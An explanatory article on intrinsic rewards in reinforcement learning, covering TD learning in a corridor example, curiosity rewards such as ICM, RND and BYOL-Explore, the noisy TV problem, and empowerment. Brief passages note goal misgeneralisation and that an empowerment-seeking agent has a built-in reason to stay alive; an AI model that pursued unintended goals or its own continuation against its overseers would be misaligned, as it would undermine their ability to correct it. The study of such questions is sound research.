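# Intrinsic rewards for prediction and control as a source of agent goals

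## Rewards, value functions and goals

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical signal, called the reward. An engineer usually writes the rule that produces the reward for one task, such as 1 for winning a game of backgammon and 0 for losing. The agent computes an intrinsic reward from its own learning or abilities, for example from how much better it now predicts what it sees, or from how much its actions affect what happens next. Researchers have built such rewards into learning systems since the early 1990s, at first under names like curiosity and boredom. Intrinsic rewards give an agent something to pursue before anyone sets it a task, and may lead it to pursue goals that its designer never specified.

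### States, actions and returns

At each time step, the agent is in a state s, which is the information it has about its situation when it chooses an action. It takes an action a, the state changes to s′, and it receives a reward r, a single number that may be negative and is very often zero. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, which changes as it learns. The policy is written π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in state s.

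The agent's task is to make the sum of all future rewards large, even where that means giving up the next one. Most work uses the discounted return,

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the third step adds 0.81 to the return.

The value function V(s) is the agent's estimate of the return it will collect from state s onwards if it follows its policy. The agent receives rewards directly but has to learn values, which are predictions. Some agents also learn a world model, which predicts what will follow from a given action. An agent with a world model can plan by predicting the results of possible actions before taking any of them.

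### Learning values in a corridor

In a simple example, an agent walks through a corridor of three cells, from A to B to C, and then leaves through an exit. The step through the exit gives a reward of 1, and every other step gives 0. All value estimates start at 0, and the exit's value stays at 0 because the walk ends there.

After each step the agent compares its old forecast with a newer one. The difference is the prediction error of reward, or TD error (for "temporal difference"):

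δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is the old forecast. r + γV(s′) is a forecast of the same quantity made one step later, and it uses slightly more information because a real reward has replaced a predicted one. The agent moves the old forecast part of the way towards the new one, V(s) ← V(s) + αδ, where α is the learning rate. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 0.9.

On the first walk, the steps from A to B and from B to C each give δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so V(A) and V(B) don't change. The step through the exit gives δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and V(C) rises to 0.5. On the second walk, the step from B to C therefore gives δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, and V(B) rises to 0.225. V(A) first changes on the third walk, when the step from A to B gives δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0.225 − 0 = 0.2025 and V(A) rises to about 0.10.

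| | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After walk 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After walk 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| After walk 3 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| In the long run | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

Entering B never gives any reward, yet B ends up with a value of 0.9. A learned value can also persist after the reward that produced it is removed. Suppose someone switches off the reward at the exit once the estimates have settled. On the next walk, the steps from A and from B produce no error, because each estimate is still consistent with the one after it. The error appears at the exit, where δ = 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 and V(C) falls to 0.5. A and B keep their old values until later walks carry the drop back to them.

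*Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) introduced the general method and contrasted it with the conventional practice of learning from the difference between a prediction and the final outcome. A conventional learner would have credited A on the first walk. The TD learner needs three walks, but it can learn before a walk ends. Computer scientists call this "bootstrapping" because the agent uses one estimate to improve another. The word can also mean using a few hand-specified rewards to start the learning of further rewards or values, so "updating from a later estimate" is a less ambiguous name for the step in the corridor.

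### Actor and critic

Values can affect behaviour through an actor-critic system, in which the policy is the actor and the value function is the critic. The Transmitter's *What is intelligence* describes the two as taking turns improving each other. The actor learns from the critic's TD error, δ. A positive δ makes the action just taken more likely in that state, and a negative δ makes it less likely.

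Suppose cell B has a side door into a closet, where the walk ends with no reward. On the second walk, the step forward from B produced δ = 0.45, so the actor strengthened "go forward" at B although that step brought no reward. Later, when V(B) is 0.9, a step into the closet gives δ = 0 + 0 − 0.9 = −0.9, and the actor weakens that action. The closet carries no penalty, so δ is negative only because the agent had come to expect more. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, compares this to secondary reinforcement in animals, in which a stimulus that has repeatedly preceded food becomes a reinforcer itself.

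If the agent has a world model, it doesn't need to try the closet. At B, it predicts that going forward leads to C and scores that plan at 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. It predicts that the side door leads to the closet and scores that plan at 0, so it goes forward. The learned value function determines this choice. The actual reward comes afterwards and, through δ, corrects the scores that the agent will use next time.

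In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 6. Big picture of motivation*, Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, proposes that the human brain has a related structure. One part of the brain generates thoughts and plans, each of which yields a scorecard in a genetically standardised format. Hardwired circuitry combines the scorecard with signals such as pain and metabolic status, then sends back "ground truth" signals. The brain keeps or discards the thought based on these signals. On this account, the hardwired circuitry intervenes while a plan is still only a thought, earlier than in the plain actor-critic scheme.

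### What the agent is rewarded for, what it values, what it aims at

In the corridor the agent is rewarded for one thing, the step through the exit. It values several: C at 1, B at 0.9, A at 0.81. What it aims at is a further matter, and the record of rewards does not settle it. Suppose the exit has been green throughout training. "Get to the exit" and "get to the green thing" would have earned exactly the same rewards, so training gives no ground for preferring one over the other. Put the green paint on the closet door and the two come apart. (A goal that matched the reward in training and departs from it in a new situation is a case of goal misgeneralisation.)

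The common statement that a reinforcement learning agent "maximises reward" therefore combines two claims. The first is that the training algorithm changes the policy in directions that raise reward, which is true more or less by construction. The second is that the trained agent's plans aim at reward, which may be true of some agents and false of others, and the update rule does not guarantee it. From here on, "goal" means what the agent's plans aim at, regardless of what the reward function rewards.

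Heroin is a good test case because most people would find it rewarding but do not value it. The essay *Human preferences as RL critic values* argues that a critic system may govern most human behaviour, and that an AI system built on similar lines would have a fairly simple place to read and edit its values. A commenter on the essay objects that his own reward circuitry would respond strongly to heroin, and that the fact that he does not value it is stored in the actor, as a product of the life he has led. The disagreement is partly about terms, since the commenter uses "critic" for the circuitry that issues reward and the essay uses it for the learned estimate of value. The reward would be high if he took heroin, but the learned value of taking it is low because he never has. The remaining factual question is whether that low value is stored in the critic or the actor. A person who considers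 taking heroin and recoils is using something like a critic, but if the idea never comes to mind, the habit is in the actor. Most people probably have some of both.

Values can also change without any reward. de Font Reaulx gives the example of someone who wants a donut, reads "600 calories" on the label, and wants it less. A TD update like the one in the corridor could not cause this change, because the person has not eaten anything. De Font Reaulx says that in the standard formulation the agent learns from reward, and reward is also the target. He proposes to separate these roles. A hidden parameter θ fixes what has basic value for the agent, and the target is the best long-run value under θ. A reward signal is an observation that bears on this target, to be weighed alongside other evidence such as a label. The standard formulation is a special case of this one. The donut example shows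 that "valued" cannot simply mean "followed by reward in the past", though it leaves open whether brains or useful machines work the way he proposes.

### Extrinsic and intrinsic reward

Textbook diagrams of reinforcement learning show the reward coming from the agent's environment, which makes every reward look extrinsic. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Chentanez, Barto and Singh (2004) split the environment into two parts, because an animal's reward signals come from processes in its own brain. The external environment is the world, and the internal environment lies within the animal or robot and contains the component that issues rewards. They call the whole body the "organism", and the learning agent is the part of it that does the reward-based learning. A pat on the head counts as a reward in this scheme only because the internal environment turns the touch into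 a reward signal.

Their diagram, like Barto's later one, calls the component that issues rewards the "critic". Barto warns that this component is different from the adaptive critic, the learned predictor of return inside the agent. It is less confusing to call the component that issues rewards the reward function and keep "critic" for the learned value function.

However, the redrawn boundary puts all rewards inside it, so it does not separate them into two kinds. Barto and Şimşek, in *Intrinsic Motivation For Reinforcement Learning Systems*, accept that "all reward is intrinsic" and instead distinguish rewards by the purpose of the reward function. For them, an extrinsic reward comes from a function made for a particular problem, and an intrinsic reward comes from one made to help with learning across a wide class of problems. By 2012 Barto described a continuum with no sharp line. In his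 account, eating bears directly on survival and reproduction, while play and exploration affect them through a long and uncertain chain of causes, and we call the rewards for activities with such indirect effects intrinsic. He still thinks the distinction is useful in practice.

Purpose and evolutionary history are hard to infer from a reward formula, so a working definition can use the formula's inputs instead. An extrinsic reward is given for a result in the world that the designer wants, and an intrinsic reward is computed from the agent's own state, such as its prediction errors or its range of options. One check is to compare two agents that take the same action in the same place with the same result. Both must get the same backgammon reward, but their rewards for surprise can differ if only one of them predicted the result.

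A robot's reward for a full battery is harder to classify because the charge is inside the robot, and two robots in the same spot can have different charges. Barto distinguishes "vegetative" from "informational" features of the internal environment. Battery charge, like blood sugar, is vegetative, while memories, beliefs and expectations are informational. Intrinsic reward, as discussed below, depends on what the agent has learned or can do. A battery reward is better classed as extrinsic, since the designer wants a charged robot. The distinction is less clear in animals because the reward of drinking, for example, depends on both the water and the state of the body.

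An agent may well receive intrinsic and extrinsic rewards at once, and the two can conflict. Barto and Şimşek point out that adding an intrinsic reward in effect changes the problem the agent is solving, so it may pursue its intrinsic goals at the expense of the task. They suggest letting intrinsic rewards fade over time, or giving the agent a developmental phase with only intrinsic rewards and then a mature phase with only extrinsic ones, though they admit that such a strict separation is unrealistic.

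None of these definitions requires an intrinsic reward to be learned. A designer can write a fixed formula for it by hand, making it as hand-specified as a point for winning at backgammon. Barto places intrinsic rewards in the agent's primary reward function, alongside food and pain. He cites a large body of animal research in which curiosity and play do not depend on earlier pairing with food or any other biological need, so an animal does not have to learn to value novelty.

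### Two senses of "learned intrinsic reward"

The phrase "learned intrinsic reward" is nevertheless common, and it has two meanings. The playroom of Chentanez and colleagues illustrates one of them. Their simulated agent has an eye, a hand and a visual marker, in a room with a light switch, a ball, a bell, a toy monkey and blocks that turn music on and off. Changes in light and sound count as salient events. When the agent brings one about, its intrinsic reward is

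rⁱ = τ(1 − P)

where τ is a constant and P is, roughly, the probability that the agent's learned model gave to that event. With τ = 1, an event that the model gave no chance earns 1. Once the model puts it at 0.5 the same event earns 0.5, and at 0.95 it earns 0.05. The agent repeats the new trick until the reward has nearly gone, and moves on. If it later turns on the light from a situation it has not met before, P is low again and the reward returns.

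The reward for the light switch changes over the agent's life because the agent learns the model that supplies P. The formula stays the same. The designers chose the formula and the value of τ, and they decided that light and sound are what matter in a playroom. Most curiosity rewards also apply a fixed formula to learned quantities, as does empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions can affect its future.

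In the other sense of the phrase, the reward function is learned because training, search or evolution sets its parameters. Barto describes experiments in which he and his colleagues automatically searched over whole reward functions. They let simulated agents learn from each candidate in several environments and scored the candidate by how well those agents did on a separate measure of "evolutionary fitness". The inner loop of such a system trains an agent on a given reward, and the outer loop changes the reward based on the result. If an outer loop adjusted τ, the playroom agent would have a learned reward function, though a very small one.

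Researchers can distinguish a fixed reward formula from a learned reward function by presenting the same event at two stages of training while holding the agent's model constant. The fixed formula must return the same number both times, but the learned function may return a different one because its own parameters have changed.

Neither sense is the same as having a learned value function. In the corridor, the agent learned that B was worth 0.9, but the reward function did not change. Barto suggests that a situation acquires value within one lifetime because it predicts reward, much as an activity such as play becomes rewarding over many generations because it predicts reproductive success. The first process changes the agent's estimate of value, and the second changes the reward function.

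Animals seem to start life with a reward function shaped by evolution and to learn the rest. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* summarises Byrnes's view that the brain has a learning subsystem, which starts out much like an untrained neural network, and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem, which sets the learning subsystem's goals, priorities and reward signals. A designer of artificial agents could try a much sparser reward function, made up of a few formulas for prediction and control that stay fixed while the agent's model, values and policy develop. Can a few fixed rewards like these give an agent goals of its own?

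## Rewarding an agent for learning to predict

Curiosity rewards are the oldest formulas of this kind. An agent earns them for experience that is surprising, informative or good for its world model. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed two versions. By his own account (Schmidhuber, 2010), in 1990 he rewarded an agent in proportion to its world model's prediction errors, which leads it to look for whatever it can't predict. In 1991 he instead rewarded expected improvements in those predictions, so the agent looks for whatever it is getting better at predicting.

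*Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) describes a controller that learns to seek situations in which it expects to learn something. The system has four neural networks and uses Q-learning, which learns a value for each action in each state. It estimates how reliable its world model's predictions are, and its reward is the rate at which that reliability rises. Schmidhuber found that, in an artificial environment with random outcomes, the system could outperform earlier ones, which gathered data by methods such as random search.

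### Four formulas

*Merits of Curiosity*, by Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, compares intrinsic rewards in small simulated worlds where the agent can keep a tally of everything that has happened, which makes the definitions short. P(s′|s, a) is the probability that the agent's world model gives, before the agent acts, to arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s.

Novelty depends on how rarely the agent has visited a state. The reward is −log p(s′), where p(s′) is the fraction of its time so far that the agent has spent in s′. With logarithms to base 2, a state that took up half of the agent's time gives 1 bit, and a state that took up one step in 1,024 gives 10 bits. Adding a small constant to the counts keeps the reward finite for states the agent has never visited. An agent with a camera hardly ever gets exactly the same image twice, so its designer has to replace the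 count with an estimate of density. Several methods compared in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) do this by measuring the distance from a new state to its nearest neighbours in memory.

A prediction-error reward depends on how the agent reached a state. It can be the surprisal, −log P(s′|s, a), or the squared distance between the model's prediction and the actual outcome. This error concerns what the agent observes, whereas the TD error in the corridor concerned reward. An unexpected trapdoor that drops the agent back into the room where it started produces a high prediction error but very little novelty.

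Information gain is the amount by which an observation changes the model. Gruaz and colleagues compare the model's predictions for the same state and action before and after the update:

IG = Σ P_old(x) log [P_old(x) / P_new(x)]

The sum, which runs over every possible next state x, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It is 0 if the update changes nothing. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) uses the Bayesian definition, which compares the agent's beliefs about which environment it is in before and after the observation. That calculation is usually intractable in a rich environment. A common substitute is ensemble disagreement, in which the designer trains several world models on different samples of the same experience and rewards the agent where their predictions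 vary most. The models' predictions about a part of the environment differ until all the models have been trained on enough data from it.

Learning progress is the improvement in prediction. For a single observation it is

LP = log P_new(s′|s, a) − log P_old(s′|s, a)

which is how much better the updated model would have predicted what just happened. Another version keeps a copy of the model that lags behind the current one, and subtracts the current model's error from the copy's. That difference is negative where the model has got worse. (Some systems also use learning progress to choose among subtasks.)

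### A screen of coin flips

An agent watching a screen that shows a fair coin flip at every step, 1 for heads and 0 for tails, can learn only that the coin is fair. Its best prediction is then 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 whichever side comes up, and further practice can't reduce that error.

To work out the other rewards, we assume the model estimates the chance of heads as (heads + ½) / (flips + 1), the updating rule of Gruaz and colleagues for two outcomes. The estimate starts at 0.5, and one flip of heads moves it to 0.75. After ten flips, five of them heads, another heads moves it only from 0.5 to 0.54. After a hundred flips, fifty of them heads, another heads moves it from 0.5 to 0.505. The table shows the reward for the next flip in each case, which is the same for heads or tails.

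| Flips already seen | Squared error | Information gain (bits) | Learning progress (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.005 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.00007 | 0.014 |
| In the long run | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

Ensemble disagreement also disappears as the models get more data. Five models that have each been trained on a few flips of a fair coin might put the chance of heads at 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, with a variance of 0.02. After a thousand flips, their estimates will all be close to 0.5 and the variance will be close to 0.

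An agent rewarded for prediction error has a reason to stay at the screen forever, which researchers call the noisy TV problem. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 0.25 at every step has a discounted value of 0.25 / (1 − 0.9) = 2.5. Suppose the room also has a puzzle on which the agent's squared error is 1 at the first try and halves with each further try. If the agent can switch freely, it will work on the puzzle until the error falls below 0.25, which takes three tries, and then return to the coin permanently. The playroom agent would have the same problem if coin flips counted as salient events, because P would settle at 0.5 and every flip would earn half of τ.

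Elmoznino and colleagues prove more generally that the expected surprisal of an observation equals the information it carries about the environment plus the randomness that would remain if the agent knew the environment perfectly. If the agent starts by treating every possible bias of the coin as equally likely, the expected surprisal of the first flip is 1 bit, of which about 0.28 is information about the coin and 0.72 is noise. Once the agent knows that the coin is fair, the surprisal is still 1 bit, but all of it is noise.

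Whether novelty passes the test depends on how many different pictures the screen can show. A screen that shows one coin has only two. If the agent has spent half its life watching them, each has taken up a quarter of its time and gives a reward of only 2 bits, while a corner visited once in a thousand steps gives about 10, so the agent soon leaves. But a screen with twenty coins has more than a million patterns, nearly all of them new to the agent. An agent that counts exact pictures could watch it almost indefinitely, so the designer would have to count something coarser.

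### ICM, RND and BYOL-Explore

The best-known curiosity systems of the past decade nevertheless use a form of prediction error, partly because the agent already computes this error while training its world model. The systems differ mainly in what the agent has to predict.

Deepak Pathak and colleagues introduced the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) in 2017. It predicts features of the next observation instead of its pixels. A neural network turns each observation into a list of numbers called features. An inverse model uses the features from before and after a step to predict which action the agent took, and training this model shapes the features. A forward model uses the earlier features and the action to predict the later features. The reward is the distance between that prediction and the features the network computes.

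Since the features only have to help identify the action, training does little to make them include things that the agent can't affect. The features should therefore leave out a coin that flips by itself, and the reward for mispredicting it should disappear. But if the agent presses a button to flip the coin, a change on the screen is evidence of the press, so the features have to include the screen and the prediction error persists.

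In Random Network Distillation (RND), which Yuri Burda and colleagues published in 2018, a network with fixed random weights turns the current observation into a list of numbers. A second network learns to produce the same numbers from the same observation, and its error is the reward, so RND need not predict the future. The error is small for observations like those the agent has often seen and large for unfamiliar ones, which makes RND work much like a measure of novelty. The single coin has only two pictures, so the second network soon learns the right output for both and the reward falls to zero.

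BYOL-Explore, which Guo, Thakoor and colleagues, in *BYOL-Explore*, presented in 2022, looks several steps ahead. It computes its reward as follows.

1. An encoder turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a recurrent network (one with a memory that it carries from step to step) summarises the history so far.
2. Starting from that summary, another recurrent network runs forward for up to K steps. It receives the agent's later actions but none of the later observations. A predictor estimates the encoding of each future observation.
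3. When an observation arrives, a slowly updated copy of the encoder produces the correct answer. The system scales the prediction and the answer to length 1 and takes the squared distance between them, which lies between 0 and 4.
4. The system adds up the errors of all the earlier predictions about that observation, and divides the sum by a running estimate of the standard deviation.
5. It subtracts a running average and replaces negative results with 0. If the average is 1.2, an observation that scores 1.7 gives a reward of 0.5, and one that scores 0.9 gives nothing.

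The errors from step 3 also train the world model, so a single objective drives both learning and exploration. Step 5 directs the agent to the worst-predicted parts of the world first.

Guo and colleagues tested the system on the ten Atari games that are hardest to explore, adding the intrinsic reward to the game score with a weight of 0.1. It did better than ICM, RND and an agent with no intrinsic reward, and a version that trained on longer sequences beat human players on all ten games. The system also reached human level on most of eight 3-D tasks where earlier agents had needed human demonstrations to make real progress. Replacing the slowly changing targets with fixed random ones, which makes the system more like RND, sharply lowered the Atari scores. Predicting only one step ahead raised them slightly. However, Guo and colleagues describe most Atari games as fairly deterministic, so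 the games contain few coin screens and are an easy test of a prediction-error reward.

### The swimmer that never reaches the ball

A curiosity reward can also fail when there is plenty to learn. Hadi's *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents (Reece Keller)* describes a video from a talk by Keller, the lead author of the 2026 comparison. In the video, a simulated swimmer that ICM rewards for prediction error twitches its joints in place and never goes near a ball in the water that it could play with. The explanation given is that twitching produces enough prediction error to occupy the world model, so nothing pushes the policy towards more structured behaviour.

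Nothing about the coin remains to be learned, but the agent could keep learning about the swimmer's joints for a long time because they obey physics, so switching to information gain would not obviously help. The problem may have more to do with how far away the ball is. Twitching gives a reward on the next step, while reaching the ball takes a swim that the agent has never made, so its value function has no estimate of what the agent would find there. Even with a good estimate and γ = 0.9, a reward 30 steps away counts for only about 4% as much as an immediate one.

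Hadi concludes that ICM fails in continuous control, meaning tasks with smoothly variable movements. That seems too strong, since the account of the swimmer gives no measurements and Keller and colleagues found ICM useful in a continuous control task. They let agents explore with a simulated walking body and then taught them to run. Among the agents that sensed only their own joints and movements, ICM combined with one of the three types of world model saved the most practice. Their version of ICM worked on the features of a strong world model, and the agent trained its policy on imagined sequences. The swimmer example shows that the same reward formula can give poor exploration in a different agent.

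### Mazes with sinks, sources and noise

Gruaz and colleagues tested the same agent with different rewards in different worlds. The agent knows nothing at the start, remembers everything, and plans with the model it has built. Each world has 100 states, 64 of them in four rooms and the rest in corridors. In the first class of worlds, all the rooms are ordinary. The second has a sink, a room with 50 extra one-way connections leading into it, so agents keep returning to it. The third has a source, a room with 50 extra connections leading out, and the fourth has a room in which actions lead to random neighbours. The fifth mixes all of these.

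The researchers tested six rewards, including novelty, surprisal and information gain, but not learning progress. They ran each agent for 2,000 steps in 50 worlds of each class and measured how many states it had not visited, how far its model was from the true transition probabilities, and how unevenly it had spread its visits.

Information gain was usually best for finding new states and building an accurate model, while novelty was best for spreading visits evenly. In worlds with a sink, however, novelty-seeking agents found new states faster, because agents that sought information tried every untested action, and many of those actions sent them back to the sink. In worlds with a source, an accurate model required many visits to the same room, which novelty discourages. As with the coin screen, agents that sought surprisal stayed in the random room once they had learned enough about the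 rest.

Gruaz and colleagues found that the layout of a world alone could reverse the ranking of the rewards. In one series of worlds, they kept the number of states the same but changed their arrangement from a straight line to a branching tree. Novelty was among the best rewards in the line and among the worst in the tree, both for finding states and for model accuracy. This was because the agent in the tree would often follow one branch to new states and leave the neighbouring branches untried.

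They then combined two rewards:

R = α × information gain + (1 − α) × novelty

Across 135 further classes of worlds, agents with α set to 0.5 or 0.75 almost always did about as well as the best single-reward agent on all three measures. An α of 0.75 also worked well when agents had to find an extrinsic reward, whether it was there from the start or appeared after 2,000 steps, announced or not.

This is the best evidence for a general-purpose formula, but it comes from worlds small enough for an agent to count every state. The researchers also tuned how random the agent's choices were separately for each combination of reward, measure and class of world, which a designer who doesn't know the world in advance can't do.

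### Adding noise on purpose

Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) tested the coin problem more directly. They started from the problem that measuring learning progress normally takes a lot of computation, because the agent must repeatedly retrain its world model within each episode. A sequence model already trained on many environments can instead use in-context learning, improving its predictions as it receives more of the current episode as input, with no change to its weights. The researchers asked whether such a model's prediction errors are enough to compute a good curiosity reward.

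Elmoznino and colleagues prove that no reward built from finitely many of these predictions equals the expected information gain in every environment. The learning progress formula above is also hard to apply, because it requires the updated model to predict again a transition it has just seen, and there is no general way to make the in-context model do that. They instead hide one observation from the model and measure how much worse it predicts the rest of the episode.

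The outlook is better when each trial is independent of the last, as when an experimenter can choose any test next. The true information gain is then at least the expected value of the substitute and at most the expected learning progress. The substitute approaches the true information gain as episodes get longer.

All three of their test environments are of this independent kind. In the first, the agent chooses points at which to measure an unknown function, and measurements are much noisier in some squares of a checkerboard than in others. The second is the code-breaking game Mastermind, and its noisy version has one "evil" colour that the game silently replaces with a random colour in any guess. In the third, the agent must discover how potions transform stones, and the noisy version has a type of stone that turns into something random. The researchers scored each agent by how well a predictor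 could use the data the agent had collected.

Without noise, surprisal was about as good as the other rewards in the two games. With noise, agents trained on surprisal did worse than agents that acted at random in all three environments. In the function task, their score fell during training even as their reward rose. Learning progress and the hidden-observation reward still worked well in every case. However, the experiments don't resolve the harder case of an agent that moves through a maze or a house, where trials aren't independent.

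### World models that help with later tasks

Keller and colleagues measured whether the experience that a reward leads an agent to collect makes later tasks easier, which is closer to what an engineer would want to know. They put 24 intrinsic objectives into the same basic agent and sorted them into three families. The nine in the curiosity family cover prediction error, information gain and learning progress. The four in the entropy family reward visits to thinly explored regions, so they correspond to novelty. The eleven in the competency family, including empowerment, reward control over outcomes. The families are not sharply separated, since RND is in the curiosity family but works much like a novelty reward.

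The agents explored without task reward for one million steps in a suite of simulated bodies, or five million in Craftax, a survival game in which players gather materials and craft tools. In one test, the researchers trained a policy for a task entirely inside the learned world model, before the agent had practised the task. When the agents sensed their own bodies directly, many exploration objectives led to performance that matched a fully task-trained agent's. In Craftax, the best objective reached 51% of a fully task-trained agent's performance, and plain prediction error did particularly well.

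In another test, the agents kept their world model and stored experience and then practised the task. Never Give Up, a reward that multiplies novelty within the current episode by an RND measure of novelty over the agent's whole life, gave the best result in Craftax. After 500,000 steps of practice, the agent that had explored with this reward scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for an agent that started from scratch. The new agent needed about 3.1 million steps to catch up. This comparison leaves out the five million steps of exploration, so exploring first is more efficient only if exploration takes few resources or many later tasks reuse what the agent learned.

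The following gains over starting from scratch are percentages of a fully task-trained agent's score, averaged over nine combinations of task, senses and type of world model.

| Objective | What it rewards | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|
| Proto-RL | Distance from remembered states | 25.8 |
| Never Give Up | Recent novelty × lifelong novelty | 23.8 |
| RND | Error in copying a random network | 20.1 |
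| Disagreement | Variance among five models | 19.8 |
| Vanilla Curiosity | Plain prediction error | 17.7 |
| ICM | Prediction error in action-related features | 12.8 |
| APT variant | Distance from remembered states | −1.7 |

The methods in the top and bottom rows reward nearly the same thing, but they differ in how they represent a state and choose what to compare it with. Those details evidently matter more here than the choice between novelty and prediction error. Plain prediction error also beat ICM, a more elaborate method of the same kind.

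Keller and colleagues conclude that curiosity is the strongest family overall, but that no single objective is best everywhere. The ranking of families deserves some caution because it compares the best four members of each, chosen using the same results, and the entropy family has only four members while curiosity has nine.

Results for prediction error differ across the three studies. It ranked near the top in Craftax but below random behaviour on the checkerboard, and differences in noise probably explain most of that gap. Prediction error is a reasonable reward in a nearly deterministic environment, but a bad one where the agent can find a steady source of randomness. If the designer can't rule out such a source, information gain and learning progress are safer, though they take more computation and can send an agent back to a sink. Adding a novelty reward helps with sinks. No formula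 is best in every environment. A mixture of novelty and information gain is a sensible default, but nobody has yet shown that it works as broadly outside small mazes as it does in them.

### When there is nothing left to learn

The rewards differ most once the agent's model is accurate. Gruaz and colleagues simulated this stage by giving their agents the true transition probabilities and observing them for 10,000 steps.

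A novelty-seeking agent keeps moving even when its model is perfect, because its reward depends on visit counts and is highest on average when it visits every state equally often. If the world later changes, it will find the change fairly soon. An agent that seeks surprisal settles in the random room, because once its model is perfect, the expected surprisal of an action is just the randomness of its result. In a fully deterministic world, it would then get no reward.

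For an agent that seeks information gain, the reward goes to zero in every state. The values also fall to zero, but after a delay, as they did in the corridor, so the agent may keep returning for a while to places where it used to learn. When all the values are equal, it chooses its actions at random. An agent with the combined reward would then seek only novelty, since only the novelty term is left.

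A real environment may be too large or too changeable for an agent ever to finish learning about it. But each time the agent masters part of it, such as a room or a toy, the intrinsic reward for approaching that part disappears. Rewarding information gain or learning progress can therefore give an agent a long series of temporary goals and a good world model, but no lasting preference about what happens in the parts of the world it already understands.

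## Rewarding an agent for control over its surroundings

Curiosity rewards fade as an agent learns about its surroundings, but a reward for control can persist. Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can affect its future. An agent in a room with three unlocked doors has as much control on its thousandth visit as on its first. In *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed empowerment as an alternative to utility functions that engineers must design and adjust for each case.

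Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment – an Introduction*, explain empowerment with the example of a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle to open, because they prefer to be prepared. They can state this preference without working out how a corkscrew would change their lives. Empowerment is an attempt to measure preparedness in a way that an agent could calculate from its immediate surroundings, whatever its body or task.

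### Control in bits

Mutual information is the amount that one thing tells you about another. If a friend flips a fair coin out of sight and reports the result truthfully, the report carries 1 bit. If the friend picks an answer at random, it carries nothing. For an agent in state s, the two things are its action A and the next state S′:

I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

H is entropy, or average surprisal. The first term is an observer's uncertainty about the next state before learning which action the agent took, and the second is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference measures how much the next state depends on the action.

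This quantity also depends on the agent's habits. An agent that always goes left scores 0, however many exits the room has. Empowerment removes the habits by taking the best possible mix of actions:

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

Empowerment is what engineers call a channel capacity. If the agent's actions are the message and the later state is what is received, empowerment is the largest number of bits the agent could send. Klyubin and his colleagues define it using a sequence of n actions and the state at the end of that sequence.

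Without randomness, the capacity is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes. For example, an agent on a grid can stay put or move one cell in any of four directions, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is.

| Position | Cells it can be in after one step | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 5 | 2.32 |
| Corner | 3 | 1.58 |
| Dead end | 2 | 1 |
| Locked in a single cell | 1 | 0 |

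In the corner, an agent that chose its five actions equally often would stay put three times in five and score 1.37 bits. It reaches 1.58 bits by ending up in each of the three cells a third of the time. The bottom row is the limiting case, which *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) describes as every action leading to the same next state. Salge and colleagues equate zero empowerment with the agent's death, so an agent that seeks empowerment has a built-in reason to stay alive.

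An agent rewarded with E(s) will leave the dead end and avoid the corner, but all open floor is equally good. Longer action sequences give open cells different rewards. In two steps, an agent in the middle of a large room can reach 13 different cells, or 3.70 bits, while an agent with one free cell between it and a wall can reach only 12, or 3.58 bits. As the horizon grows, the reward draws the agent towards the middle of the room.

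Some kinds of control are invisible over a single step. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, describes an environment in which an agent takes two binary actions. The environment always displays 0 after the first action. After the second, it displays 1 if the two actions differed and 0 if they matched. One-step empowerment at the start is zero because the first action has no visible effect, but two-step empowerment is 1 bit.

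### Coins, buttons and switches

The screen of coin flips, which traps an agent rewarded for prediction error, gives no empowerment. An observer's uncertainty about the next flip is 1 bit both before and after learning the agent's action, so empowerment is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. With a light switch, learning the action reduces the observer's uncertainty about the light from 1 bit to 0, so empowerment is 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

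A button that flips the coin falls in between. Suppose the coin shows heads. Not pressing leaves it at heads, and pressing gives heads or tails with equal chance. The best mix is to press 40% of the time, so tails comes up 20% of the time. The outcome then has 0.72 bits of entropy. Knowing the action reduces this to 0.40 bits on average, so the button gives the agent 0.32 bits of control.

If the agent must fix its actions in advance, ten steps are no better than one, because any sequence that includes a press leaves the coin equally likely to show heads or tails. But an agent that watches the coin can press until it shows tails and then stop. Within ten steps this works 1,023 times in 1,024, which raises the capacity to about 0.99 bits. Much recent work therefore uses a closed-loop version of empowerment, in which the agent chooses each action after seeing the result of the last. *Goal Revelation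 as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) also treats the whole trajectory as the outcome, instead of just the end state. Two steps across open floor give 25 distinct paths, so empowerment under that definition rises from 3.70 bits to 4.64. Empowerment figures can be compared only if they use the same horizon and the same definition of outcome.

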